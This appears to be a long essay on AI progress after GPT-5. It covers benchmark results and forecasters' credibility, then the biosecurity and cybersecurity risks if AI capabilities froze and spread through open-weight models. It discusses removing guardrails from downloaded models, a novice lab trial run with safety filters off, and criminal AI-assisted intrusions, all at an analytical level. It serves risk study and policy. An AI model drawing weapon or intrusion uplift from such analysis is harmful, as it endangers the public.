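Two tests published after GPT-5 came out show the change most clearly. The first consists of small turn-based games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out both the rules and the goal. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), humans could solve every game while frontier models scored under 1%. The second, the Remote Labor Index, gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for and counts how often the result is at least as good as the human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues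 introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a score of 41.3% for the company's newest model, about twice that of any other model in its comparison.

| Test | Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | March 2026 | Best frontier model | Under 1% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
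| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |
| Remote Labor Index | October 2025 | Best agent | 2.5% |
| Remote Labor Index | November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The September score comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize's November figure in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

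The software around the model greatly affects ARC-AGI-3 scores. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. When ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra also preserve its hidden reasoning from one move to the next, its best score rose from 62.7% to 99.9%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the later GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with a special setup. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% in the official test. The Decoder reported that it lost its reasoning after every action in that test. GPT-6 Astra's gain of 37 points, with no change to the model, suggests that people might still get much more out of frozen models by improving the software around them.

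These results are hard to reconcile with the forecast of gradual advances. The Brookings commentary on AI research also fits poorly with later events. Fourteen months after the commentary appeared, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Two days later, the company revealed that an unreleased model had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous open questions in mathematics.

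The sceptics may still have been right that larger initial training was bringing smaller gains. As Bengio and colleagues reported, improvements have come increasingly from what developers do after initial training. Newport knew about those later methods but took them for mere tuning, which was probably his main mistake. He inferred from the decline of one method that the technology was declining. Byrnes had warned against the same inference, although the replacement method arrived within months and still used language models, which he had not expected to get that far.

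Marcus didn't think Astra had refuted him. He had campaigned for years for AI that builds explicit symbolic models of the world, and Astra did something similar, writing down the rules and objects of a game in a compact notation of its own. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he said the model was apparently a genuine advance and that he felt vindicated by its methods. He also said that success on the test didn't prove AGI, and he expected plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world. ARC Prize agrees that success on the test doesn't prove AGI, since its games have fixed rules and definite goals. In another post, *OpenAI’s amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*, Marcus accused enthusiasts of the fallacy of composition, which is inferring that a whole has some property because a part has it.

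At the end of 2025, the review *AI in 2025* still judged that AI had become much more impressive over the year but not proportionally more useful. The Remote Labor Index is better evidence against that complaint than any puzzle, because clients had paid for its projects. The best model's success rate on these freelance projects rose from 2.5% to 41.3%, which is an increase in usefulness even though it still fails on more than half.

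But the failure of these forecasts is weak evidence about whether a stall will come later. Suppose that a lasting stall has a 10% chance of beginning in any given year. The chance of getting through three years without one would still be 73%, so the record since 2023 is about what one would expect, and the chance of a stall beginning within the next ten years would be 65%. A high score also doesn't show that the method behind it will keep working, just as GPT-4's success didn't show that larger models would always bring such large gains. Data or energy could run short whatever the models scored in November 2026.

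The episode shows how hard it is to recognise a plateau while it is happening. In August 2025, a disappointing product looked to many intelligent people like the end of a trend. A real plateau would look much the same at first, and observers would need years to tell the difference.

### What a real stall would cost the researchers

Some officials in Washington were quick to draw conclusions from GPT-5. David Sacks, who led AI policy for President Trump, said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser, said that the idea of imminent AGI had been harmful and was "now effectively proven wrong". Kokotajlo, *AI 2027*'s lead author, called these statements "deranged and/or dishonest", but he also thought that AI policy was getting worse.

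A year earlier, *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared* (Leicht, 2024) had described how this could happen. During a plateau, policymakers see few new dangers and lose interest in regulation, while the industry presses them to remove rules so that progress can resume. Policymakers also come to distrust people who predicted rapidly growing risks, even when those people propose something new.

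Experiments on other warnings suggest that the fear of this reaction is common. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies with 5,342 participants, which found that people hesitate to warn of unlikely disasters because they expect blame if nothing happens. In one of the studies, 500 AI researchers worried more about criticism for raising an unlikely but severe AI risk than for raising a likely but moderate one, although both were equally important to prepare for. The fear is justified, since even judges and lawyers thought a warning less defensible when the disaster didn't occur. A long stall could therefore discourage researchers from giving warnings, as well as discredit them.

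Money might be less of a problem, at least for a while. The Effective Altruism Forum post *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* predicts a financial crash far larger than the collapse of FTX, but says effective altruists' funding is unlikely to dry up. It also expresses hope that the crash will make them rethink their beliefs about AI. Over thirty years, however, donors who give because they expect superintelligence soon would have less and less reason to continue. Researchers who test existing models would still have plenty to do, while those who specialise in controlling superintelligence might have to find other work.

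These losses are real, but they affect a small profession, and some would result from good news. If superintelligence were never coming, society would need fewer people to prepare for it, and most of those people would be glad to lose their jobs for that reason.

A field's reputation is also a poor guide to the danger it studies. *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* illustrates this with a boy who warns of a small chance of a wolf. Suppose one forecaster gives a 5% chance of catastrophe within ten years and another gives none. If the ten years pass quietly, the first had given a 95% chance to what happened and the second 100%, so the odds that the first is right, relative to the second, fall by only a twentieth. If the first had instead given a 90% chance of catastrophe, those odds would fall by nine-tenths.

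A forecaster who gives only small probabilities should still lose credibility if enough warnings come to nothing. After fifty separate 5% warnings that don't come true, the odds that the forecaster's estimates are right fall to about 8% of where they began. This is why the blog worldspiritsockpuppet recommends collecting people's predictions and scoring them over time, so that nobody has to denounce every warning that doesn't come true or excuse every alarmist. Extinction warnings are hard to score even then, because nobody would be left to record a correct one.

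By this standard, a thirty-year stall would count heavily against anyone who had been confident that AGI would arrive by 2030. It would count much less against the claim that superintelligence would be dangerous once built, because nobody would have built it. It would be reasonable to be somewhat more doubtful of people's views on the danger after they had misjudged the pace so badly, but predicting the pace and judging the danger call for different knowledge. Marcus disagreed with the short forecasts all along, and he also wants much more work on AI safety.

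Marcus argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that the forecasters' exaggerated warnings gave AI companies free publicity and helped persuade the US government that it had to have the technology, so that people who wanted to slow AI down sped it up. He says the warnings also drew attention away from present harms such as cybercrime and deepfake pornography. If he is right, the exaggeration has already hurt the public, whether or not progress ever stalls.

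The researchers' loss of standing did not last long. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that a post by Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives", had more than 110 million views by September 2026. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, backed him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Many people took this for marketing ahead of Anthropic's share sale, so the researchers still had a credibility problem, but critics were no longer complaining that AI had stopped improving.

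A real stall would not rescue AI safety researchers in that way. Campaigners against nuclear weapons have kept the public's attention for decades without a catastrophe, but they can point to weapons that exist and have killed people. Safety researchers could point only to the models already in use, and their warnings about more powerful ones would sound more theoretical every year.

This would harm the public mainly if the stall ended. Leicht points out that during a plateau, computing power would keep getting cheaper and AI would become more deeply embedded in everyday products. A new, better method could therefore improve and spread much faster than language models did, at a time when few people were still listening to warnings. He advises policymakers and policy advocates to say openly that progress may pause, and he advises governments to build enough expertise to follow the field through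 quiet and busy periods.

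## Biological weapons and the spread of models that no longer improve

Even if AI never improved again, the danger of people using it to do harm could grow as capable models spread. At the start of a standstill, a few companies would control the best models and could refuse to help with dangerous biology. Some years later, people could run equally good models on their own machines, where no company could block their requests. This spread matters most in biology because one successful attack could kill a very large number of people.

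### Access without better performance

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why followers catch up when leaders stop. They begin with the cost of training. In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a program that could label a standard set of photographs with 93% accuracy, and by 2021 it cost $5. Better chips provide more calculations per dollar, and better algorithms get more out of each calculation. If a developer spends i dollars, the chips turn the money into f_h(i) calculations, and the algorithms turn those into a model with performance

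p = f_a(f_h(i))

When either function improves, a given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A given sum of money also buys more performance, which they call the performance effect. The two normally occur together. Small developers reach last year's frontier while the biggest spenders move on to a new one, so the biggest spenders usually discover dangerous abilities first and have some time to prepare defences.

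This changes when performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so spending more barely improves them. At a ceiling, the performance effect fades but the access effect continues until small developers have roughly what the leaders have. A capability freeze would impose such a ceiling on the whole field. The leaders' one remaining advantage would be that they could afford to run many more copies of the same model, which they could use for defence.

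### How a fixed capability spreads

Most people who misuse AI will never train a model, so the cost of running one matters more to them. Part of that cost is hardware, and Epoch AI estimates that since 2023 a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year. If that continued for ten years, a dollar would buy 54 times as much. It may well not continue, because the improvement has come in spurts, with almost none from early 2023 to mid-2024.

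Chips explain only a small part of the fall in prices, however. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on standard tests fell by a factor of five to ten a year between April 2024 and November 2025. On a test of difficult science questions the yearly factor was 5.3, roughly the product of 1.4 for cheaper hardware, 3.2 for better algorithms and 1.2 for stronger competition between suppliers. Algorithms could keep improving during a freeze as long as they made models cheaper and not better. This would be hard to police under a legal halt, because a technique that cuts the cost of a model to a third would normally also help a leading company build a stronger one.

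Prices would probably fall more slowly as the freeze went on, because a new capability seems to get cheaper quickly at first and then more gradually. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of achieving the highest scores on the science test fell 31-fold a year, while the price of achieving the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. Epoch AI had earlier found declines of between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, but warned that the fastest declines might not last.

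Buyers of the newest models hardly notice these falling prices. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that the price of text from low-cost models halves about every 1.1 years, while flagship prices show no clear trend. One reason is that companies keep replacing their flagships with models that do more work per answer, which made frontier performance 3 to 18 times more expensive each year in Gundlach and colleagues' data. A freeze would largely end that increase, and today's best models would start to get cheaper, as less advanced models already do.

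Open-weight models are the most important channel for misuse. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run or alter them. Users can also remove their guardrails, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were three months behind the best closed ones on average, and in May 2026 it put the gap at four months. The gap is wider for some abilities. For hacking, Britain's AI Security Institute put it at four to seven months, according to Semafor, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October 2026. FutureSearch cites a US government evaluation that placed one Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, eight months behind.

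These estimates all measure how far open-weight models trail a frontier that is still moving. If the frontier stopped and open-weight developers kept their pace, anyone could download a model as good as the best less than one year into a thirty-year freeze. None of the estimates is for biology, where the lag could be longer, but even with a lag of three years, such a model would be available for the remaining twenty-seven.

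The largest open-weight models need expensive machines, but smaller models soon catch up with them. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that a single gaming chip costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the best models of six to twelve months earlier. The real gap may be somewhat longer, because developers often tune small models to do well on particular tests.

Users would also learn to get more from the same model by asking better questions and noticing when its answers are wrong. Programmers would build better tools around it, which can improve results a lot. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, for example, jumped when the model could keep its hidden reasoning between moves. In biology, such tools might connect a language model to specialised databases or laboratory robots.

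A strict freeze, in which chips, tools and smaller models also stopped improving, would close most of these channels but not all of them:

| Channel | Capability freeze | Strict freeze |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | Open | Closed, although factories could make more of the same chips |
| Open-weight models reach the frontier | Open | Closed to new models, but companies could publish existing ones and thieves could leak them |
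| Users learn | Open | Open |
| Better supporting tools | Open, up to what the best-equipped users can do today | Closed |

Nobody can stop users from learning, or take back a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. A legal ban on all training would stop open-weight developers from catching up only if it also applied to developers who had never been near the frontier. Pilz and colleagues expect such a ban to become harder to enforce during a long pause, because the access effect keeps increasing the number of developers governments have to watch.

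### A formula for the yearly risk

The chance that somebody carries out a successful biological attack with the help of AI in a given year is roughly

N × s × p

where N is the number of people with access to a capable model that will not refuse them, s is the share of those people who try in that year, and p is the chance that an attempt succeeds. The approximation works as long as the result is small. Suppose that one person in 100,000 tries each year and that one attempt in 100 succeeds. These numbers are invented, and the only thing that changes from row to row is the number of people with access.

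| People with access | Attempts per year | Yearly risk | Risk over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | One every ten years | 0.1% | 3% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 1% | 26% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | About 10% | 95% |

Wider access alone can turn a remote danger into a near certainty, since the model, the people's skill and their inclination to violence are the same in every row.

The table assumes that each new user is as dangerous as the existing ones, which is probably wrong. Organisations that have access to a frontier model without biology safeguards in December 2026 have passed some kind of vetting, so the first unvetted users would be more dangerous than these organisations. Later users would be less dangerous, because people determined to make a weapon will go to a lot of trouble to get a suitable model early, and most of those who download it later will probably have harmless purposes. N might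 then grow a hundredfold while the number of attempts grew only threefold.

The formula also includes attacks that would have succeeded without AI. The danger from AI depends on how much it adds to p, and there is now some experimental evidence on this for people without training.

### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest and longest randomised trial of whether language models help novices with complex work in a real biology laboratory. From June to August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. The team randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. The companies' safety filters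 were off so that refusals would not hold people back.

The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of producing a virus from its known genetic sequence. They were given goals but no instructions, and they had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), which is not a meaningful difference. AI users did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding against 55.3%, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They also generally got further through the work, leading at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that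 AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

The models often gave wrong answers about materials and genetic sequences, and novices would have found these errors hard to spot. Participants with and without AI both named YouTube as their most helpful resource. People who had AI thought it less useful after eight weeks than after two, while people who didn't have it came to think more highly of it. Those who used AI more did not do better at growing cells. This is weak evidence against the idea that users of a frozen model would steadily learn to get more out of it, since participants had only four hours of training and eight weeks of practice, far less than users would have in a thirty-year standstill.

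The trial was less sensitive than its designers had planned. They had assumed that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would complete the central tasks. So few people in either group succeeded that the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial therefore rules out an enormous effect on novices, but the effect could still be large enough to be worrying.

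Hong and colleagues also left out some of the hardest parts of a real project. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, didn't have to obtain materials, and never had to combine the separate tasks. For most of the trial they used models released before July 2025. GPT-5 arrived only on the 28th working day, in the seventh calendar week. Frontier models have improved a great deal since then, so the result applies much better to a freeze that began in mid-2025 than to one that begins in December 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate.

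Even so, a factor of 1.4 changes how the table above should be read. Suppose one person a year attempts an attack, with a 1% chance of success without AI. If AI raises that chance to 1.4%, the risk over thirty years rises from 26% to 34%. With a factor of 2.6, the top of the plausible range, it rises to 55%. Those would be serious increases, but they would not grow if more people who had no intention of attacking got the same model. Wider access could multiply the danger a hundredfold only if AI enabled people to do what they could hardly do without it, or led many people to try who otherwise wouldn't. The trial offers a faint sign of the second effect, since more of the people with AI got started on the tasks.

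### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic tests its models against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Its September 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5.1 defines the lower one, CB-1, as the ability to meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

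In 2026, Anthropic judged that several of its models had reached the lower threshold and none had reached the higher one, but it became less sure about the higher one. In June, it called its decision on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In July, it placed Claude Opus 5 between the two thresholds. In September, it placed Mythos 5.1 there too, "with some uncertainty". Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Anthropic also judged Mythos 5.2 to be below the higher threshold. He agrees, but doubts that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump.

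A year of progress could explain much of the apparent conflict between the judgement about the lower threshold and the laboratory trial, in which AI made no clear difference to people with a basic background. Caution could also explain some of it, since a company that is unsure whether a model can help an attacker has good reason to assume that it can. In the June and July reports, Anthropic wrote that it would "treat" its models as having CB-1 capabilities, which is a decision about safeguards as much as a finding about novices.

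Outsiders have reasons to be careful with these judgements. Anthropic sets the thresholds, runs most of the tests and sells the models. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that the company changed the wording of the higher threshold in 2026. The old wording covered helping moderately resourced teams that had expert support. The new wording requires a model to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic called this a clarification, but a model that greatly helped a good team without replacing its best specialist would be further from meeting the new wording than the old. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 and noted that the company's assessment depended heavily on labour-intensive tests. Such tests are slow to repeat for every new model.

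If the best model of December 2026 is judged to be below the higher threshold but is actually just above it, every open-weight model that catches up with it during the freeze will be above the threshold too. Researchers would have time to discover the mistake, but nobody could recall the copies already released.

The safeguards matter as much as the thresholds. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, because researchers and attackers can ask very similar questions. Blocking them keeps N small for as long as only closed models have the ability. Mythos 5 appeared in June 2026. If open-weight models are four to eight months behind in biology as well, anyone will be able to download a comparable model and remove its safeguards by about February 2027.

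### Hands, materials and few attackers

The sceptic still has a good case, at least about individuals, because knowledge was never the only obstacle to making a biological weapon. Laboratory work takes practical skill, and about 19 out of 20 novices in the trial failed at the central tasks despite having every advantage except a teacher. A real attacker would also have to find equipment and materials without attracting attention. Few people want to cause mass death by disease. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo did, and in the 1990s it had money and trained scientists, but its biological attacks failed.

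Even a small yearly risk accumulates over thirty years if it stays constant, as people who worry about diffusion point out. But the risk that existed before AI accumulates in the same way, so this doesn't show that AI adds much. It also gives no reason to think the yearly risk would stay constant. And not every successful attack would be an existential catastrophe. An attack with a known disease could kill thousands of people, or in the worst case many more, without coming close to ending humanity.

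A better reply is that the obstacles the sceptic cites may not last. Biotechnology would keep advancing during a freeze, and hands-on laboratory skill may not stay scarce for thirty years. If laboratory work becomes more automated, that skill will matter less, and a frozen model's advice will be worth more to someone who lacks it. Hong and colleagues note that interfaces connecting models to automated laboratory equipment could change their result.

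The sceptic's points also apply poorly to governments, which already have laboratories, materials and staff. According to Anthropic, US intelligence agencies say in their 2026 threat assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. Such a programme may lack a handful of exceptional specialists, which is the shortage that the higher threshold concerns. There are only a few such programmes, so diffusion would add few users. It would matter because a government can use an open-weight model in secret, with no company monitoring its questions. States also have reasons not to use the weapons they make, above all that a contagious disease could spread to their own populations. But their programmes can still have accidents, and staff can steal from them.

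So if AI stopped improving in December 2026, skilled and well-funded groups would be a greater concern than lone amateurs. The evidence about these groups is weaker, though, because Hong and colleagues tested amateurs and Anthropic says its own judgements about experts are uncertain.

### Would defences catch up in thirty years?

Pilz and colleagues warn that the balance between attack and defence matters most when AI is near a ceiling, because defenders can no longer count on having better models than attackers. They think biotechnology may favour the attacker. Even a very capable AI model of proteins might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model. An attacker also needs only one agent that works, while defenders have to prepare for many.

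But defenders can make attacks harder without having a better AI model than the attacker. Pilz and colleagues suggest controls on laboratory equipment and screening by companies that make DNA to order, which can check each order and the customer's identity. These measures reduce p for every attacker who needs an outside supplier, even if everyone has the model. They work much less well if some suppliers don't take part, and hardly at all against a state that can make what it needs. A long freeze would give governments time to bring in the remaining suppliers.

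Vaccines and surveillance limit the damage after an attack. Scientists published the genome of the Covid virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine that December. That was extraordinarily fast, but many people died before it was ready. Over thirty years, governments could build factories ready to make new vaccines, and they could test sewage and hospital samples for unfamiliar diseases so that vaccine development starts weeks earlier. Better masks and cleaner indoor air would help against almost any airborne disease, including ones nobody has thought of. None of this requires better AI, and the frozen models could speed up much of the research.

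Timing also favours defenders, because diffusion slows once nearly everyone who might misuse a model can get one, whereas defences can keep improving. Suppose, using the earlier invented numbers, that access grows from 10,000 people to 100,000 in the first five years and then stops. If defences never improve, the risk of a successful attack over thirty years is about 23%. If they halve an attacker's chance of success every ten years, the risk is just under 10%, and if they halve it every five years, about 5%. With the original 10,000 users and no better defences, the risk would have been 3%, so even fast progress would not quite cancel out the wider access.

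If defences never improve, the yearly risk climbs for five years and then stays at its highest level. If they do improve, it peaks around the fifth year, when access has spread and the defences are still at an early stage, and then falls. How quickly governments act in the first few years would therefore matter more than what they could achieve by the thirtieth. They would have to pay for factories and monitoring against an attack that had not happened, and each year without one would make the spending harder to justify. If they let the defences decay, the yearly risk would rise again, because everyone would still have the models.

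## Software attacks by models that no longer improve

People can repair software, which gives defenders against software attacks an advantage that defenders against disease lack. Once users install a fix for a flaw in their web browser, no attacker can use that flaw against them, whatever AI model the attacker has. Defenders can also search for flaws with the same models as attackers. A freeze might therefore make software safer over time, even as the models spread to everyone who wants them.

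### A shrinking stock of flaws

Many break-ins depend on a vulnerability, a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something its makers never intended. Any AI model can find some vulnerabilities and will miss others. If models stop improving, attackers and defenders will both still need human experts to find the flaws that are too subtle for AI. The models can reveal other flaws to attackers, but defenders who run the same models first can fix those flaws.

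People keep writing new code, however, and new code contains new flaws. Suppose that maintainers remove a share d of the remaining reachable flaws each year, and that new code adds g more. A program that starts the year with S flaws ends it with

(1 − d)S + g

The number stops changing when removals equal additions, so that dS = g and S = g/d. As an illustration, take an imaginary program with 1,000 reachable flaws at the start:

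| Share removed each year (d) | New flaws each year (g) | Flaws after 5 years | Flaws after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 51 | 20 |
| 50% | 100 | 225 | 200 |
| 50% | 500 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 5% | 100 | 1,226 | 1,785 |

Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, and each year its maintainers remove half of them and add 100 new ones. It will have 600 flaws after one year and 400 after two, and the number will then settle near 100/0.5 = 200. If the maintainers remove only 5% a year, the number will grow every year, even though the attackers' model never improves.

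Reducing the number of flaws from 1,000 to 200 protects software more when an attacker has to get through several layers of defence than when one flaw is enough. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, explains in *The zero-days are numbered* (April 2026) that Firefox isolates each website, so attackers try to combine a flaw in the code that displays pages with another in the barrier around it. If the number of each kind of flaw falls to a fifth, the number of possible pairs falls to a twenty-fifth.

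Attackers and defenders also search for flaws at the same time. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) showed why more searching by both sides tends to help attackers at first and defenders later. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each side independently finds a share p of them. Attackers can use the flaws that they find and defenders miss, which number 100 × p × (1 − p). That is 9 flaws if each side finds 10% of them, 25 if each finds 50%, and about 1 if each finds 99%. The LessWrong post *Vulnerabilities and exploits* argues that AI is now moving both sides towards finding nearly all the flaws. It adds that two sides running the same model would probably find many of the same flaws, which helps defenders further. In a freeze, both sides would eventually have the same model.

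If AI kept improving, each new model would be able to find subtler flaws. A freeze would spare defenders that, although the benefit may be modest. Anthropic (2026) announced in April that its Claude Mythos Preview belonged to a new level of AI that could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. *Vulnerabilities and exploits* guesses that Mythos Preview, together with earlier models and tools, found 70–80% of the severe flaws in the code it examined. If so, later models could find at most the remaining 20–30% in that code.

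### Whether the search ever ends

Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?*, compared how quickly different searchers run out of flaws. Machines and groups of people both find new ones more and more slowly, at a rate of roughly

a × t^(−b)

after searching for a time t. Here a sets the initial speed and b sets how quickly it drops. If b is above 1, the searcher will only ever find a limited number of flaws, and searching faster brings the end closer. If b is below 1, the flaws keep coming for as long as anyone looks. Fuzzing, an older automatic method that floods a program with inputs until something crashes, has a b of between 2 and 4. For people who work separately and pool their results, b is about 0.4, so ten times as much searching turns up about four times as many flaws.

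It is unclear which of these a frozen frontier model would resemble. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found in a single release of Firefox, and it has seen no kind of flaw that people can find but the model can't. It concluded that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can finally find them all. By Lohn and Jackson's reasoning, a model as inventive as people could be bad for defenders, because people keep finding more flaws. But their figure describes many people with different habits, and copies of one model are probably more alike.

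The evidence from curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, is mixed. In May 2026, heise online's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl* reported that Mythos Preview had found only one vulnerability in the program, which suggested that few were left. But curl's October release fixed 22, and the lead developer brought it forward because one of them was "rather significant" (Stenberg 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*). By November, the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year.

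That month an Anthropic scanning service sent the team 45 more claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team accepted five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. The count is low partly because the team had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability. The serious flaws may be running out, but one search by the best model of the spring didn't find them all. Other models, better tools and human experts may have found what it missed.

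### New features and Knuth's TeX

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, discussed why software stays insecure in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, a July 2026 essay on the blog Windows on Theory. One reason is that companies gain directly from new features, whereas a security flaw doesn't hurt them until somebody exploits it, and even then the harm often falls on other people.

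His counterexample is TeX, a typesetting program by the computer scientist Donald Knuth. Knuth froze its features when he finished version 3.0 in 1990, and later versions have mainly fixed bugs. Barak calls TeX nearly bug-free. In terms of the model above, Knuth cut g almost to zero and kept removing flaws.

Other software would keep gaining features if AI stopped improving. It might well gain them faster, since existing models already make code easy to write, and more code usually means more flaws. Mozilla warns that programs written largely by AI may become too complicated for people to understand, in which case flaws could multiply as fast as anyone can find them. The table's third row shows how this could cancel out much repair work.

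Barak is more optimistic and concludes that AI will probably help defenders more than attackers, though attackers may adopt it sooner. If writing code costs almost nothing, companies no longer have to choose between features and fixes, and AI may eventually help prove mathematically that important programs do what they should.

A freeze strengthens his case in one respect. A company could run the best available model on all new code before releasing it and fix any flaws the model finds. While AI is improving, next year's model may find flaws that this test missed. In a freeze, attackers could find them only through longer searches, better tools or human ingenuity. It is unclear how many companies would run such a test.

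### Repairs that nobody makes or installs

In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview so that they could repair important software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the organisations found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities within weeks. In June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

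Fixing flaws then became the bottleneck. Much of the internet depends on open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to write fixes. A serious flaw took two weeks on average to fix. Willison (2026) quotes Stenberg as saying that curl was receiving more than one security report a day, four to five times the rate of 2024, and that his wife had voiced concern about his working hours for the first time.

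By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects and knew of fixes for 629, about one in eight. The true share may be higher, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it and had little time to address the latest reports. But Anthropic's models had also found tens of thousands of possible flaws that no outside expert had reviewed. Companies repairing their own code went faster, fixing over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks with a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.7. The share of flaws that people fix therefore depends heavily on whether anyone pays for the work.

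A fix also does nothing until users install it. In Lohn and Jackson's data, about 80% of vulnerabilities had a fix by the day they became public, but a hundred days later only about half of machines had installed fixes for half of the vulnerabilities. Publishing a fix can also help attackers, who compare the old and new versions to see what changed. CSET's *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, a summary of the same research, estimates that if attackers and defenders could both write their code instantly, 30% more systems would be exposed after a hundred days.

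Many organisations are slow to install security fixes, even free ones. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) cites a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Such businesses have survived partly because skilled attackers were scarce and had more profitable targets. Suppose one attack in a hundred succeeds. If each attempt costs $1,000, the attacker must make $100,000 from each success to break even. If each attempt costs $10, the attacker needs only $1,000. As a frozen model became cheaper to run, each year more small businesses would become worth attacking.

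Some industrial machines and household devices can't receive updates at all, so their flaws disappear only when owners replace them. If devices last twenty years, replacement removes about 5% of these flaws a year, as in the table's last row. Hospitals and city halls, by contrast, can't afford the staff to install every fix and check every setting, a problem Barak calls the "schlep factor". He expects AI agents to take over much of this work. Existing models may already be good enough to do it, so a freeze wouldn't necessarily prevent this. But Murphy and Stone expect neglectful organisations to invest only after they have suffered serious damage.

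### Attacks that don't need the best models

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* argues that a stall in AI progress would not remove the threat, because AI attacks cost so little that criminals can fail most of the time and still make money from neglected systems. When the paper appeared in February 2026, the best AI agents still did badly on several hacking tests, with a top score of 12.5% on one of them.

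Events since then support the paper's claim that existing systems were dangerous enough. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in which lone criminals and a political activist each attacked several victims, in campaigns that would have required many skilled people a year earlier. A group that Anthropic connects to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and automated much of the work. In another case, criminals used AI agents to do nearly all the work of breaking into a software company and taking data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

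None of these intrusions involved Mythos or Fable, so attackers could still move to better models after a freeze began. Anthropic's report can't show how common such attacks are, because the company picked its most notable cases, sees only how people use its own models, and sells security tools. GovTech Review's *Anthropic study reports on AI use in cyber attacks* (2026) describes a broader sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned. The study found that attackers were using AI in the later and more complex stages of their operations.

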